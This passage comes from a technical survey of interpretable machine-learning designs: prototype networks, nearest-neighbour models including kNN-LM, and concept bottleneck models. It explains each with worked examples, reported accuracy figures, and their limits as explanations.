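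Soria and colleagues applied this procedure to trained ProtoPNets, adding matches from strongest to weakest until no permitted combination of the rest could change the prediction. Correctly classified images needed an average of 217 matches on birds, 194 on flowers, 68 on pets and 12 on cars. Ten matches were usually enough only on handwritten digits, where the average was 9. Misclassified images needed more, for example 352 on birds and 141 on cars.

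These counts are conservative because the guarantee also covers combinations of similarities that no real photograph could produce. A user may therefore be safer relying on ten matches than the figures suggest, but has no proof of this.

Another method uses geometry to infer more from each fact, which here concerns one prototype at one position in the image. For example, if a patch is at distance 0.5 from one prototype, and that prototype is at distance 3 from a second, the patch must be between 2.5 and 3.5 from the second. The method adds facts until they guarantee the prediction, then removes any that the guarantee doesn't need. A different, smaller set of facts might still exist.

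For correct predictions on CIFAR-10, a dataset of very small photographs, this took about 7 facts instead of 37. On birds it took 671, and a misclassified bird took all 98,000 combinations of 2,000 prototypes and 49 positions.

In August 2026, Soria, Grastien and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond L₂*, extended the method to designs that do not measure ordinary distance. For birds, adding the strongest matches first, they found these averages:

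| Architecture | Matches needed | Accuracy (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 314 | 83.9 |
| Gaussian ProtoPNet | 95 | 81.4 |
| ProtoPool | 67 | 82.5 |
| TesNet | 58 | 86.8 |
| PIP-Net | 18 | 82.7 |

The Gaussian version gives each prototype a spread as well as a position. The size of the smallest sets varies widely between photographs. For PIP-Net, the average is 18 and the standard deviation is 38. Its smallest sets were larger on other data, averaging 30 for pets and 103 for flowers.

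*Beyond L₂* attributes PIP-Net's short explanations to its last layer, where most weights are zero and none is negative. Listing the few prototypes with a nonzero weight for the predicted class gives that class's exact score, so only the other classes' scores still need bounds. ProtoPNet connects every prototype to every class, so many small contributions can add up. None of the models had been pruned, which would have shortened the lists. The guarantee covers only similarity scores, so even a short list doesn't establish what the pictured prototypes mean.

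### Encoding each part in isolation

In vision transformers, attention spreads information across the whole image. In *Metonymy in vision models undermines attention-based interpretability*, Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2026) measured this spread by training simple classifiers to predict features of a bird's head from the vectors for its wings, and the reverse. With the transformer DINOv3, these classifiers did almost as well as classifiers given the vectors for the part being predicted.

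Correlations between body parts could explain some of this, since species with a certain head often have a certain wing. Aniraj and colleagues therefore repeated the test with each part isolated before the transformer processed it, so that only these correlations could help. The gap between right and wrong parts was then much larger, which shows that the transformer had been mixing information between parts. They propose using the same two stages to fix this, with one transformer finding the parts and another encoding each part without seeing the rest.

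*Keeping Parts Honest* (Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams, November 2026) uses isolation to test existing models. It encodes each region that a model uses in its explanation from that region's own patches alone, then retrains the last layers under the same restriction. The table gives accuracy on birds in per cent. All the models use transformer backbones.

| Model | Original | Isolated | Isolated and retrained |
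|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 82.9 | 42.6 | 54.3 |
| ProtoPFormer | 84.0 | 35.7 | 43.1 |
| ProtoViT | 82.5 | 0.7 | 15.4 |
| PDiscoFormer | 88.8 | 55.9 | 85.1 |

The figures for the retrained networks are the fairer test, because the original networks had never seen isolated regions. After retraining, PDiscoFormer, which divides the object into a fixed set of parts, loses 3.7 points of accuracy, while the three prototype networks lose between 29 and 67. ProtoViT's result partly reflects the size of its regions, which contain at most four patches. With larger parts, its accuracy on isolated regions was 44.8 per cent.

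Tomczyk and colleagues ran a test on pixels, which does not depend on retraining. When they replaced a part in the image with a plain colour, a blur or noise, the existing part and prototype models still assigned it 62 to 108 per cent of its original evidence.

Their own model, IsoPartFormer, builds isolation into the design. It divides the object into six parts without human labels, and a transformer encodes each part separately. Because some evidence lies in combinations, the model also encodes each of the 15 possible pairs of parts, letting the two exchange information in the last few layers. Every class has a learned prototype for each part and each pair. The logit is the sum of 21 terms, each measuring how well one part or pair matches its prototype:

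logit = Σ (part terms) + Σ (pair terms)

part term = s · w · (cos(f, P) − 1)

Here *f* is the part's vector, *P* is the class prototype for that part, *w* is the part's share of the object's area, *s* is a learned scale, and cos is the cosine of the angle between the vectors. Each term is a penalty that is 0 for a perfect match and negative for a poorer one. Pair terms have the same form, with equal weights.

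Tomczyk and colleagues checked the isolation by replacing one part of an image with the same part from an image of another class. On the datasets of similar classes, such as bird species and aircraft models, the new part's term favoured the class it came from in 57 to 80 per cent of cases and the original class in at most 0.5 per cent. The other parts' terms changed by at most 0.044. In a separate test on birds, they compared each part's claimed contribution with the effect of removing that part from the image. The rank correlation between the two was 0.94, compared with at most 0.34 for the other models.

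Isolation lowers accuracy on birds, aircraft and cars by between 0.7 and 3.2 points compared with the same model using full attention. It also prevents the model from using the background. The best model without isolation was more accurate on three of the four datasets of general objects, and Tomczyk and colleagues suggest that background helps to recognise things like ships.

IsoPartFormer's explanations also have limitations. A pair term cannot be divided between its two parts. Like PIP-Net, the model has no projection step, so the training images shown beside each part are only illustrations. The transformer that divides the object into parts processes the whole object, so a part's boundaries can still depend on what lies outside it.

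### Faults of the picture and faults of the architecture

A fault is in the display if a different display would correct it without any change to the network. ProtoPNet's rectangle is one example, since tracing the receptive field shows which pixels a vector can depend on. Showing only ten matches is another, because the remaining similarities are available and a program can work out how many the user needs. But the architecture determines the length of the full list, and a display of 217 matches is accurate but unreadable.

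Mixing information across the image is a fault of the architecture. When a vector depends on the whole photograph, only the whole photograph can show it accurately, so the explanation no longer identifies a part. Isolating image regions from one another or using a small receptive field removes this fault but lowers accuracy somewhat.

The difference between how the network measures similarity and how a person judges it also comes from the architecture, and neither remedy removes it. In the car experiment, the pictures were accurate because the prototypes were the vectors of headlights and doors. Likewise, a beak encoded on its own can still match a prototype because of its colour, texture or compression artefacts, and a picture of the beak does not show which of these caused the match.

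## How do nearest-neighbour designs decide from stored examples?

A nearest-neighbour model compares a new photograph with stored training examples, rather than with learned vectors as a prototype network does. The simplest version, *k-nearest neighbours*, finds the *k* examples whose hidden states are closest to the new photograph's and predicts their most common label. If *k* is 5 and the nearest photographs show four cardinals and one blue jay, the model predicts "cardinal".

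The explanation is the list of stored examples that voted on the prediction. Each is already a real example, so the model needs no projection step. These five examples fully determine the prediction, whereas a ProtoPNet for birds needed more than 200 matches to guarantee one. However, a person who sees only the five cannot easily check that they are the nearest, because, as *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (2022) notes, that requires access to the whole stored set.

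As with prototypes, a designer can delete a bad example without retraining, and the next-nearest example then takes its place in the vote. But the deleted example may still influence the backbone.

### Neighbours at every layer

Papernot and McDaniel (2018), in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, took a network that was already trained and held a vote at every layer instead of only the last. For each layer, their method finds the 75 training examples whose hidden states point in the direction most similar to the new input's. It then counts the votes against each class *j*:

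α(*j*) = number of neighbours, over all layers, whose label is not *j*

The method judges whether a count is high by comparing it with counts from a calibration set of several hundred labelled examples not used in training. The score *p*(*j*) is the share of calibration examples that had at least as many votes against their own correct label as the new case has against class *j*. The method predicts the class with the highest *p*. This approach comes from *conformal prediction*, a family of statistical methods that compare a new case with held-out cases whose answers are known.

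Suppose a network with four layers, and so 300 votes, receives a photograph of a bird:

| Class | Votes for | Votes against | Calibration examples with at least as many against (of 750) | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cardinal | 240 | 60 | 300 | 0.40 |
| Blue jay | 45 | 255 | 15 | 0.02 |
| Crow | 15 | 285 | 3 | 0.004 |

The method reports two numbers with its prediction of "cardinal". *Confidence* is 1 minus the second-highest *p*, here 0.98, and is high because no other class has much support. *Credibility* is the highest *p*, here 0.40. A photograph of a teapot might split the votes almost evenly. Every class would then have far more votes against it than normal, and credibility would be close to zero.

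The accuracy of Deep k-Nearest Neighbors was within 0.3 percentage points of the original network's on three image datasets. When Papernot and McDaniel gave a digit classifier pictures of letters, the method's credibility score averaged 6 per cent, while the original network's top probability averaged 33 per cent. For a house-number classifier given photographs of animals and vehicles, the averages were 15 and 52 per cent.

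The two scales are not directly comparable, because credibility varies widely on ordinary inputs too. A user who rejects every input with credibility below 10 per cent should expect to reject up to about a tenth of ordinary inputs.

### Class averages

Some designs save space by keeping only an average for each class instead of every example. Snell, Swersky and Zemel introduced prototypical networks in 2017 for learning new classes from a few examples. The network averages the hidden states of each class's examples and assigns a new input to the class with the nearest average. Adding a bird species requires only a few labelled photographs and no retraining.

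Despite its different description, this rule is close to an ordinary output layer. For a hidden state *z* and a class average *c*,

−‖z − c‖² = −‖z‖² + 2c·z − ‖c‖²

The first term is the same for every class, so it cannot affect which class is chosen. The remaining terms form a linear output layer with weights 2*c* and a constant −‖c‖². A user can therefore see where the weights came from, but the hidden state they multiply is as opaque as before.

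An average also does not correspond to a particular picture. Male cardinals are red and females are mostly brown, so their average may not resemble any real bird. *Visual Recognition with Deep Nearest Centroids* (2022) describes a classifier with several centres for each class. It can also restrict the centres to real training images, which people can look at, much as projection does for prototypes.

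### Distance as a warning

A simple vote ignores how far away the neighbours are. The five nearest neighbours of a teapot might all be crows, and the vote for "crow" would be unanimous however distant they were. An ordinary output layer can be overconfident in a similar way. In the small bird classifier, the hidden state 2, 0, 1 gave "cardinal" a probability of 87 per cent. A hidden state ten times as large, 20, 0, 10, would give logits of 35, 15 and −10 and a probability above 99.99 per cent, even if no training photograph had a hidden state near it.

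*A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (2022) defines a model as *distance aware* if its uncertainty reflects how far an input is from the training data. A standard classifier's confidence depends on how far the input is from the boundary between classes. The paper's method, SNGP, replaces the output layer with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that becomes less certain farther from its training data. It also constrains the backbone to roughly preserve distances between inputs, because the output layer could not tell a teapot from a crow if the backbone gave both the same hidden state.

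The earlier version of this work, *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (2020), gives the example of a chatbot trained to answer questions about the weather. Users may ask about other topics, and those questions have no correct answer among the categories the chatbot was trained on. A distance-aware model can flag such a question as unfamiliar, but it does not show the user any stored case.

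### A language model that looks up examples

Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Generalization through Memorization*, added a nearest-neighbour vote to a trained language model. A language model predicts text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. Their version, kNN-LM, first processes a collection of text and, for each token, stores an entry containing the hidden state for the preceding text and the token itself. These entries form the *datastore*.

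To continue a new text, kNN-LM finds the stored hidden states nearest to the current one, and each votes for the token that followed it. A neighbour at squared distance *d* has a weight of e^(−d), and the model rescales the weights to add up to 1. This gives a probability *p*_kNN for each token, which the model mixes with the original model's probability *p*_LM:

p = λ · p_kNN + (1 − λ) · p_LM

One test passage describes a singer who appeared as Micaela "in Bizet's", and the next word is "Carmen". The original model gave this word a probability of 0.167. The table shows three passages that kNN-LM retrieved. The distances are invented to keep the arithmetic simple.

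| End of the stored passage | Next word | Squared distance | e^(−d) | Share of the vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "five new operas to the theatre, including Bizet's" | Carmen | 1 | 0.368 | 0.665 |
| "based on themes from Georges Bizet's" | opera | 2 | 0.135 | 0.245 |
| "premieres of such operas as Bizet's" | Carmen | 3 | 0.050 | 0.090 |

"Carmen" receives 0.755 of the vote. With λ = 0.25, which worked best on Wikipedia text, its final probability is 0.25 × 0.755 + 0.75 × 0.167 = 0.31. In the real system, which used 1,024 neighbours, "Carmen" received 0.624 of the vote.

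About 40 per cent of that 0.31 comes from the original model and cannot be traced to any stored example. With λ = 0.25, the neighbours can add at most 0.25 to a token's probability, so if a token is predicted at 0.9, at least 0.65 comes from the opaque original model. The neighbours therefore give a true but partial explanation of each prediction.

Khandelwal and colleagues measured the benefit in *perplexity*, where lower is better. A perplexity of 16 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 16 equally likely tokens. On Wikipedia text, kNN-LM reduced perplexity from 18.65 to 16.12, even though its datastore held only the model's own training text. In another test, a model trained on 100 million tokens and given a datastore of 3 billion reached 13.73, better than the 15.17 of a model trained on all 3 billion.

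The stored examples take up a lot of space. Wei, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *MLP Memory*, put the datastore for 5 billion tokens at 40 terabytes, or about 8,000 bytes for each token, whose text takes up only about four. Compression greatly reduces this. Geng, Zhao and Rush (2024), in *Great Memory, Shallow Reasoning*, fitted 610 million tokens into 44 gigabytes, though that is still about 20 times the size of the text. The search also slows the model down. Wei and colleagues trained a smaller network to imitate the neighbours' vote without searching, and it produced text six times as fast as kNN-LM. However, it retrieves no examples for a user to inspect.

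### Better recall than reasoning

Lower perplexity does not always mean better answers. Geng and colleagues added datastores to three language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The neighbours often helped a little on tasks where matching patterns in the text is mostly enough, such as judging whether a review is positive. On tasks that require reasoning, scores usually fell slightly, though a few rose. Llama 2's largest drops were from 41.8 to 38.3 per cent on difficult science questions and from 14.8 to 12.1 per cent on school mathematics problems.

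One cause is that neighbours match the wording of a question more than its meaning. When asked for the largest supermarket chain in the UK, the original model correctly answered Tesco. When it also used neighbours, it answered Asda, because one stored passage followed the words "Supermarket giant" with "Asda".

Geng and colleagues then built datastores in which the neighbours always included the correct answer. The table shows Llama 3's scores as percentages.

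| Questions | Model alone | With general datastore | With the answer always retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary science (OpenBookQA) | 55.8 | 53.8 | 95.6 |
| Search-engine queries (Natural Questions) | 23.6 | 24.0 | 46.4 |
| Questions that combine several facts (HotpotQA) | 25.1 | 24.5 | 49.9 |

Better retrieval would help, but on two of the three sets the model still scored below 50 per cent even when the retrieved neighbours included the answer. Other neighbours can outvote the right one, and voting cannot combine two passages into a new conclusion.

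Geng and colleagues lacked the resources to test a larger datastore, but thought it was unlikely to change the result. Wei and colleagues later tested kNN-LM with a large Wikipedia datastore on five sets of questions. The average score rose by only 0.4 points for Llama 2 and 0.5 for Mistral, and the score for combining facts barely changed. This confirms that the neighbours add little to reasoning, but doesn't show that they do much harm.

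*Long-Tail Crisis in Nearest Neighbor Language Models* (Nishida, Morishita and colleagues, 2025) found, across a whole test set, that kNN-LM's overall gain came from common tokens. For tokens that occurred fewer than about 100,000 times in a datastore of 117 million, the neighbours gave the correct token a lower probability on average than the original model did. A rare token was usually not among the retrieved neighbours. Khandelwal and colleagues had thought that kNN-LM helped most with rare patterns such as names and facts, but they relied on examples picked because the neighbours had done well.

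Finding relevant examples does not account for all of the gain. According to *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?* (2023), combining two different hidden states from the same model recovers 55 per cent of the gain without retrieval.

### What a neighbour leaves unexplained

The prediction is a vote among the nearest stored examples, and the backbone determines which examples are nearest. Like a matched prototype, a neighbour shows that the model placed two cases close together, but not why. *Towards Analogy-Based Explanations in Machine Learning* (2020) argues that a user who cannot understand why two cases count as similar is unlikely to accept one as a reason for the decision on the other.

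The nearest training examples may not show which features led to a prediction. Papernot and McDaniel examined a photograph of Barack Obama throwing an American football, which a standard image classifier had labelled "basketball" and other researchers had used to study racial bias. The ten nearest training images with that label showed seven black and three white players, often with a ball in the air, so the match could have come from skin colour, the ball, the clothing or the pose. When Papernot and McDaniel cropped out the ball, the prediction changed to "racket", which suggests that the ball mattered.

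In medicine, the hidden reason can be the hospital. Laboratories stain and scan tissue differently, and de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, tested whether this affects which images end up as neighbours. They took 2,000 tissue images, covering five cancer types and five medical centres, and ran them through ten backbones made for pathology. For each image they found the 50 nearest neighbours, then computed

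robustness index = neighbours with the same cancer type ÷ neighbours from the same centre

with both counts summed over all images. Only one backbone scored above 1, at 1.2. For the other nine, neighbours shared a medical centre more often than a cancer type.

The effect also caused errors. When a nearest-neighbour classifier using the backbone Phikon-v2 predicted the wrong cancer, the closest neighbour with that wrong label came from the same centre as the image in more than 95 per cent of cases, compared with 20 per cent by chance. A pathologist would see similar-looking tissue and its diagnosis, with no sign that the staining had produced the match.

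*PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) reports that none of 20 such models was fully robust in a later test, and that correcting both the images and the hidden states did not remove the problem. Researchers were still working on it in July 2026, for instance by fine-tuning ten backbones (*Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, 2026).

One advantage of stored examples is that they come with records, so an auditor can count how many neighbours share a hospital, a scanner or a year. These counts can reveal a bad reason for a decision, but only if the records include it and somebody thinks to check for it.

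Training can also discard distinctions that a person would expect the model to keep. Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations*, randomly merged the classes of a dataset into two groups and trained networks to tell the groups apart. Cats and trucks might then share a group. The nearest training example, measured by distance in the last hidden layer, belonged to the same original class as the test example only about 63 per cent of the time. A cat's nearest neighbour could therefore be a truck, which would accurately reflect distances in the model but baffle a person as an explanation of its decision.

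### How stable are the neighbours?

Training starts from random numbers, and a different start can produce different neighbours. *Factors Influencing the Surprising Instability of Word Embeddings* (2018) measures stability as the overlap between a word's ten nearest neighbours in two models. For the word "international", three models shared only four neighbours out of ten on average. Schumacher, Wolf and colleagues found similar instability in models of networks such as social graphs (*The Effects of Randomness on the Stability of Node Embeddings*, 2020). Overall accuracy hardly changed between training runs, but the classification of individual nodes could vary significantly.

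In a small experiment on images, *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) compared ten networks that differed only in their random start. Cats and dogs were neighbouring classes in all ten networks, but aeroplanes and birds were neighbours in only five. The networks' hidden states had two numbers each, which leaves little room to arrange ten classes, so larger networks may be more consistent.

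None of these studies reports how often the neighbours change for individual photographs or patients, but they do show that steady accuracy is not evidence that the neighbours stay the same. A lender that explained a refusal by pointing to five similar past applicants might have to point to a different five after retraining its model, even if the decision stayed the same.

Small changes to the input can also change which stored examples are nearest. In *On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors*, Sitawarin and Wagner (2019) made small deliberate changes to images of handwritten digits, which reduced the accuracy of deep k-nearest neighbours from 98.8 to 17.4 per cent. Credibility scores could not reliably detect the altered images without also rejecting many normal ones. *Defending Against Adversarial Examples with K-Nearest Neighbor* (2019) reports that neighbour classifiers withstand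 such changes better when the backbone has trained on altered images or learned without labels.

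## How does a concept bottleneck model reach a decision?

A concept bottleneck model gives its reasons as scores for named concepts, whereas a nearest-neighbour model can only point to similar cases.

The idea is older than modern neural networks, which soon overtook the early versions in accuracy. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, revived it with a simple way to convert almost any network. They resize one layer so that it has one number per concept, and train each number to match its concept. The model then has two parts:

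ĉ = g(x) and ŷ = f(ĉ)

Here *g* turns the input *x* into concept scores ĉ, and *f* turns the scores into a prediction ŷ. Training uses two losses. The concept loss measures how far the scores are from the true concept values, and the task loss measures how far the prediction is from the true answer. People therefore have to label the training examples with both the concepts and the answer.

Koh and colleagues built models for two tasks. The first is grading the severity of arthritis in knee X-rays from 0 to 3, using ten features that radiologists had assessed, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint. The second is distinguishing the 200 bird species in the CUB dataset, using 112 yes-or-no attributes such as wing colour.

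### Three ways to train the two parts

In *independent* training, *g* learns to predict the concepts, and *f* separately learns to predict the answer from the true concept values. When the model is used, *f* instead receives the scores from *g*, which contain errors that were not in its training data.

*Sequential* training trains *g* first and then trains *f* on the scores that *g* produces, so *f* can learn to give less weight to concepts that *g* often gets wrong.

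*Joint* training adjusts both parts at once to minimise

task loss + λ · concept loss

This usually predicts best, because *g* can shift its scores in whatever way helps *f*. But the scores can drift away from the concepts they are named for, which is one source of leakage. A large λ limits this drift. As λ approaches zero, the model becomes a standard network with concept names attached to one layer.

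### Accuracy on knees and birds

Koh and colleagues compared these models with a standard network of the same design, trained without the concept loss. The knee column gives the root-mean-square error, a measure of the typical error, in grades, that gives large mistakes more weight.

| Model | Error in knee grade | Birds misclassified (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0 |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3 |
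| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9 |
| Standard | 0.441 | 17.5 |
| Standard, also trained to predict concepts | 0.425 | 16.2 |

The network in the last row is the fairest baseline because it learned from the same concept labels but did not have to base its answer on them. Compared with that network, the joint bottleneck is 3.7 percentage points worse on birds and no worse on knees. Radiologists use the same knee concepts to assign the grade, so the concept list leaves out little that matters. On knees, a sequential bottleneck trained on a quarter of the data did about as well as the standard network trained on all of it.

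The bottleneck reduced errors when backgrounds were misleading. Koh and colleagues pasted each species onto one kind of background for training and shuffled the backgrounds for testing. The standard network misclassified 62.7 per cent of the birds, and the joint bottleneck misclassified 48.2 per cent. Many species share each attribute, so in training an attribute appears against many backgrounds and the model is less likely to confuse it with any one of them.

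### Correcting a concept

A person who sees a wrong concept score can replace it, and the model then recomputes the prediction. This is called an *intervention*. Suppose a model with three concepts receives a photograph of a cardinal in deep shade:

| Concept | Score | Weight for cardinal | Weight for blue jay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red plumage | 0.2 | 4 | −3 |
| Pointed crest | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| Barred wing | 0.3 | −2 | 3 |

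The logits are 0.8 + 0.9 − 0.6 = 1.1 for cardinal and −0.6 + 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.2 for blue jay, so the model narrowly predicts a blue jay. A birdwatcher notices that the plumage is red and sets that score to 1. The logits become 4.3 and −1.2, and the probability of "cardinal" rises from 48 to 99.6 per cent.

The correction changes the model's estimate of a concept without changing anything in the world. If swelling often accompanies arthritis, correcting the score for swelling can improve the predicted grade even if swelling does not cause the disease.

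Koh and colleagues simulated an expert by replacing the model's concept scores with the recorded true values. In the knee task, they started with the concepts that had helped most on separate validation data, and correcting two of the ten reduced the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. In the bird task, they corrected related attributes together, such as all the wing colours, in random order. The error fell substantially, but only after they had corrected several groups. Koh and colleagues call the bird results optimistic because the simulated expert never makes a mistake. They had also given every bird of a species the same list of attributes, so each correction supplied information about the species as well as about the photograph.

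The benefit of correcting concepts depends on how the model was trained. With all ten knee concepts corrected, the independent model had the lowest error, because its *f* was trained on true concept values. In a joint model with λ = 0.01, replacing the predicted scores with the true values slightly increased the error. Its scores were useful to *f* but did not accurately measure the concepts.

Koh and colleagues saw the ability to correct concepts as an advantage of bottlenecks over post-hoc analysis. They trained linear classifiers to predict the bird attributes from a standard network, and these classifiers were wrong 9.3 per cent of the time, compared with 3.1 per cent for the joint bottleneck. They argued that even accurate predictions would not show how to change one concept inside the network. *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models* (Marcinkevičs, 2023) later introduced a method for doing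 so. After fine-tuning, standard chest X-ray classifiers responded to corrections as well as concept bottlenecks did, and predicted better. People can therefore correct both kinds of model, but a bottleneck is distinctive because its concept scores fully determine its output.

### Concepts without human labels

Few datasets come with concept labels. *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) replaces the human labellers with two existing models. One of them, the language model GPT-3, lists the important features of each class, the things often seen around it and the broader categories it belongs to. A filter then removes long phrases, near-duplicates, concepts missing from the training images and concepts too close to a class name, because the concept "cardinal" would not explain a prediction of the class "cardinal".

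CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, then scores every training image against every concept. A linear layer on top of the backbone learns to reproduce the pattern of CLIP's scores, and the method drops any concept whose scores the layer reproduces poorly. A final layer with only 25 to 35 non-zero weights per class makes the prediction.

On ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, the resulting model used 4,505 concepts and reached 72.0 per cent accuracy. The standard network reached 76.1 per cent, or 74.4 per cent with an equally sparse final layer, so the concepts account for a little over half of the lost accuracy. Generated concepts can improve accuracy when there are very few training examples. In *Language in a Bottle*, Yang, Panagopoulou and colleagues (2023) also combined GPT-3 with CLIP, and with one training image per class their models were 11.7 per cent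 more accurate than a linear classifier without concepts.

As with prototypes, however, high accuracy does not show that the concepts are meaningful. Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, point out that when the concept layer and the output layer are both linear, they amount to a single linear layer. For a hidden state *h*,

W₂(W₁h) = (W₂W₁)h

Training can therefore produce much the same classifier whatever the concepts are called. Tapli and colleagues used random strings such as "yeoxs", or terms from Roman law, as the concepts, and the model still classified more than 85 per cent of images correctly on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. This works only with many concepts. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) reports that earlier studies found random concepts can match a standard network once there are about half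 as many concepts as numbers in the hidden state, and that the effect weakens as the final layer becomes sparser.

Tapli and colleagues address this problem by adding a non-linear step inside the part of the model that predicts the concepts. With this step, replacing relevant concepts with random words reduced accuracy by about 25 points. The modified model's accuracy therefore depends on its concept list, but this does not prove that each score measures the concept it is named after.

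Correcting concepts may also make a model less accurate when the concept set was generated automatically. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) found this in a benchmark of artificial robots, where corrections helped most models that used the other concept sets.

### Converting a trained network

Retraining a large network is expensive, so Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, leave the backbone unchanged. For each concept, they collect 50 pairs of images, one with the concept and one without, which can come from a different dataset. A linear classifier learns to separate the two sets of hidden states, and the direction at right angles to its boundary becomes the concept's vector *c*. The score for a new image with hidden state *h* is

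(h · c) / ‖c‖²

A sparse linear layer predicts the label from these concept scores. Although it is called "post-hoc", the result is a new model that predicts from concepts, not an explanation of how the original network made its predictions.

A skin-lesion classifier converted to use only eight concepts scored 0.947 at separating malignant from benign lesions, compared with 0.963 for the original, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The gap was larger on a second set of lesions, where the converted model scored 0.736 and the original 0.821. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, conversion reduced accuracy from 70.1 to 52.0 per cent, probably because the 170 concepts were too coarse to separate similar classes.

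A concept list written in advance may not match what the backbone can detect, so *Concepts from Representations* (2026) derives its concepts from the backbone. It trains a sparse autoencoder, a network that rebuilds each hidden state from a few active features, and uses a language model that accepts images to name each feature from the pictures that activate it most. A language model then rates the candidate concepts, and the method discards those that are hard to see or describe the background. *CLIP-Free, Label Free, Unsupervised Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) converts a trained classifier into a concept bottleneck model without CLIP or any concept labels, and preserves the classifier's output probabilities.

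### Recovering lost accuracy

A strict bottleneck cannot use information that its concept list omits. Yuksekgonul and colleagues therefore offer a hybrid version that adds a residual to the logits, as PCMNet does. They compute the residual directly from the hidden state and train it last, with the concept part fixed, so that it only makes up for what the concepts miss. Adding the residual raised accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 52.0 to 68.0 per cent.

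Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Embedding Models*, instead give each concept more room. For every image, the model computes two vectors per concept, *v*⁺ for "present" and *v*⁻ for "absent", and mixes them according to the concept's probability *p*:

v = p · v⁺ + (1 − p) · v⁻

If the model gives red plumage a probability of 0.1 and a person corrects it to 1, the mixture 0.1*v*⁺ + 0.9*v*⁻ becomes *v*⁺. Random corrections during training teach the final layer to respond to such changes. On photographs of celebrities, with only six concepts for 256 classes, the model was about 5 per cent more accurate than a similar network without concepts. Correcting concepts improved its accuracy further, but had little effect on models that added unlabelled numbers to the bottleneck.

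### What a side channel does to the guarantee

A *side channel* is any route by which information reaches the output without passing through the concept scores. In a strict bottleneck, two images with the same scores ĉ must get the same prediction. With a side channel *z*, the prediction becomes f(ĉ, z), so the scores alone no longer determine it.

Suppose the cardinal model also has a residual that adds 8 to the blue jay's logit because of the background. Correcting the plumage score now gives logits of 4.3 for cardinal and 6.8 for blue jay. Even with all three concepts set to their true values (1, 1 and 0), the logits are 5 and 6, and the model still predicts a blue jay. An accurate explanation could list the 8 points as "other", but a reader couldn't understand or correct them.

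Researchers disagree about whether concept embeddings count as a side channel. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues say that all information flows through the concepts, because every vector belongs to a concept. *Quantifying the Accuracy-Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (Debot and Marra, 2025) classifies the vectors as a side channel. This second view fits the guarantee better, because a person sees only the probabilities, and two images with identical probabilities can have different vectors and so different predictions. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues also found that the vectors for "has white wings" grouped birds by species, so the vectors carry more information than the concept's name suggests.

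Debot and Marra measure the dependence by running a model twice, once normally and once with the side channel replaced by something that does not depend on the input. The *Sidechannel Independence Score* is the share of inputs for which the two predictions agree. Models trained only for accuracy scored low, even when the task was to add two handwritten digits and the concepts contained all the information needed.

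A penalty on disagreement between the two runs reduces the dependence. In a model that predicted whether a celebrity looked young, the penalty moved most of the weight from unnamed numbers to concepts such as grey hair. Accuracy fell only from 84.94 to 84.75 per cent.

A simple final layer is easier to read, but it may make the model rely more on side-channel inputs that nobody can interpret. For example, if a bird belongs to a species when it has exactly one of two markings, no linear layer can work that out from the two scores. The model can get the answer right only if the side channel supplies the combination.

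A side channel does not always recover information missing from the concepts. *Measuring What Matters* left the shape of the robots' feet out of the concept list. None of the three designs that pass extra image information did better than a plain network, even with perfect corrections. The concept embedding model encoded the foot shape of unfamiliar robots, but in a form that did not carry over reliably from the familiar ones.

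Tapli and colleagues try to close the accuracy gap without a side channel by training the final layer to imitate the logits of a linear classifier on the same backbone. On the 100-class part of ImageNet, this raised accuracy from 82.3 to 85.5 per cent, compared with 91.3 for the classifier it imitated. A stronger backbone helped more, bringing the bottleneck to 96.1 per cent and the classifier to 96.6. Imitation may hide information about the answer in the concept scores, which Tapli and colleagues say researchers still need to check.

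### Uncertain and correlated concepts

An ordinary bottleneck treats each correction in isolation. If a user says that a warbler's main colour is yellow, the score for "yellow crown" stays where it was, although yellow warblers are yellow all over. Vandenhirtz, Laguna and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, make the model predict a joint normal distribution over the concept logits, which records how uncertain each one is and how they vary together. When a user corrects concept *i*, the expected logit of another concept *j* changes by

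(covariance of i and j ÷ variance of i) × (change in the logit of i)

Suppose "yellow main colour" has a logit of −1 with a variance of 1, and "yellow crown" has a logit of −0.5, which is a probability of 38 per cent. The covariance between the two logits is 0.8. The method limits the change in the corrected main-colour logit to a 99 per cent confidence region, which here allows a rise of 2.58. The crown's logit then rises by 0.8 × 2.58 = 2.06 to 1.56, which is a probability of 83 per cent. A mistaken correction would spread in the same way.

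Before any corrections, the stochastic model classified 69.9 per cent of birds correctly, compared with 67.7 per cent for an ordinary bottleneck that passes on only yes-or-no concepts. Its accuracy also rose faster over the first few corrections. Its uncertainty estimates help the user choose what to check, starting with the concept whose probability is closest to 50 per cent. Its main drawback is memory use, which grows with the square of the number of concepts.

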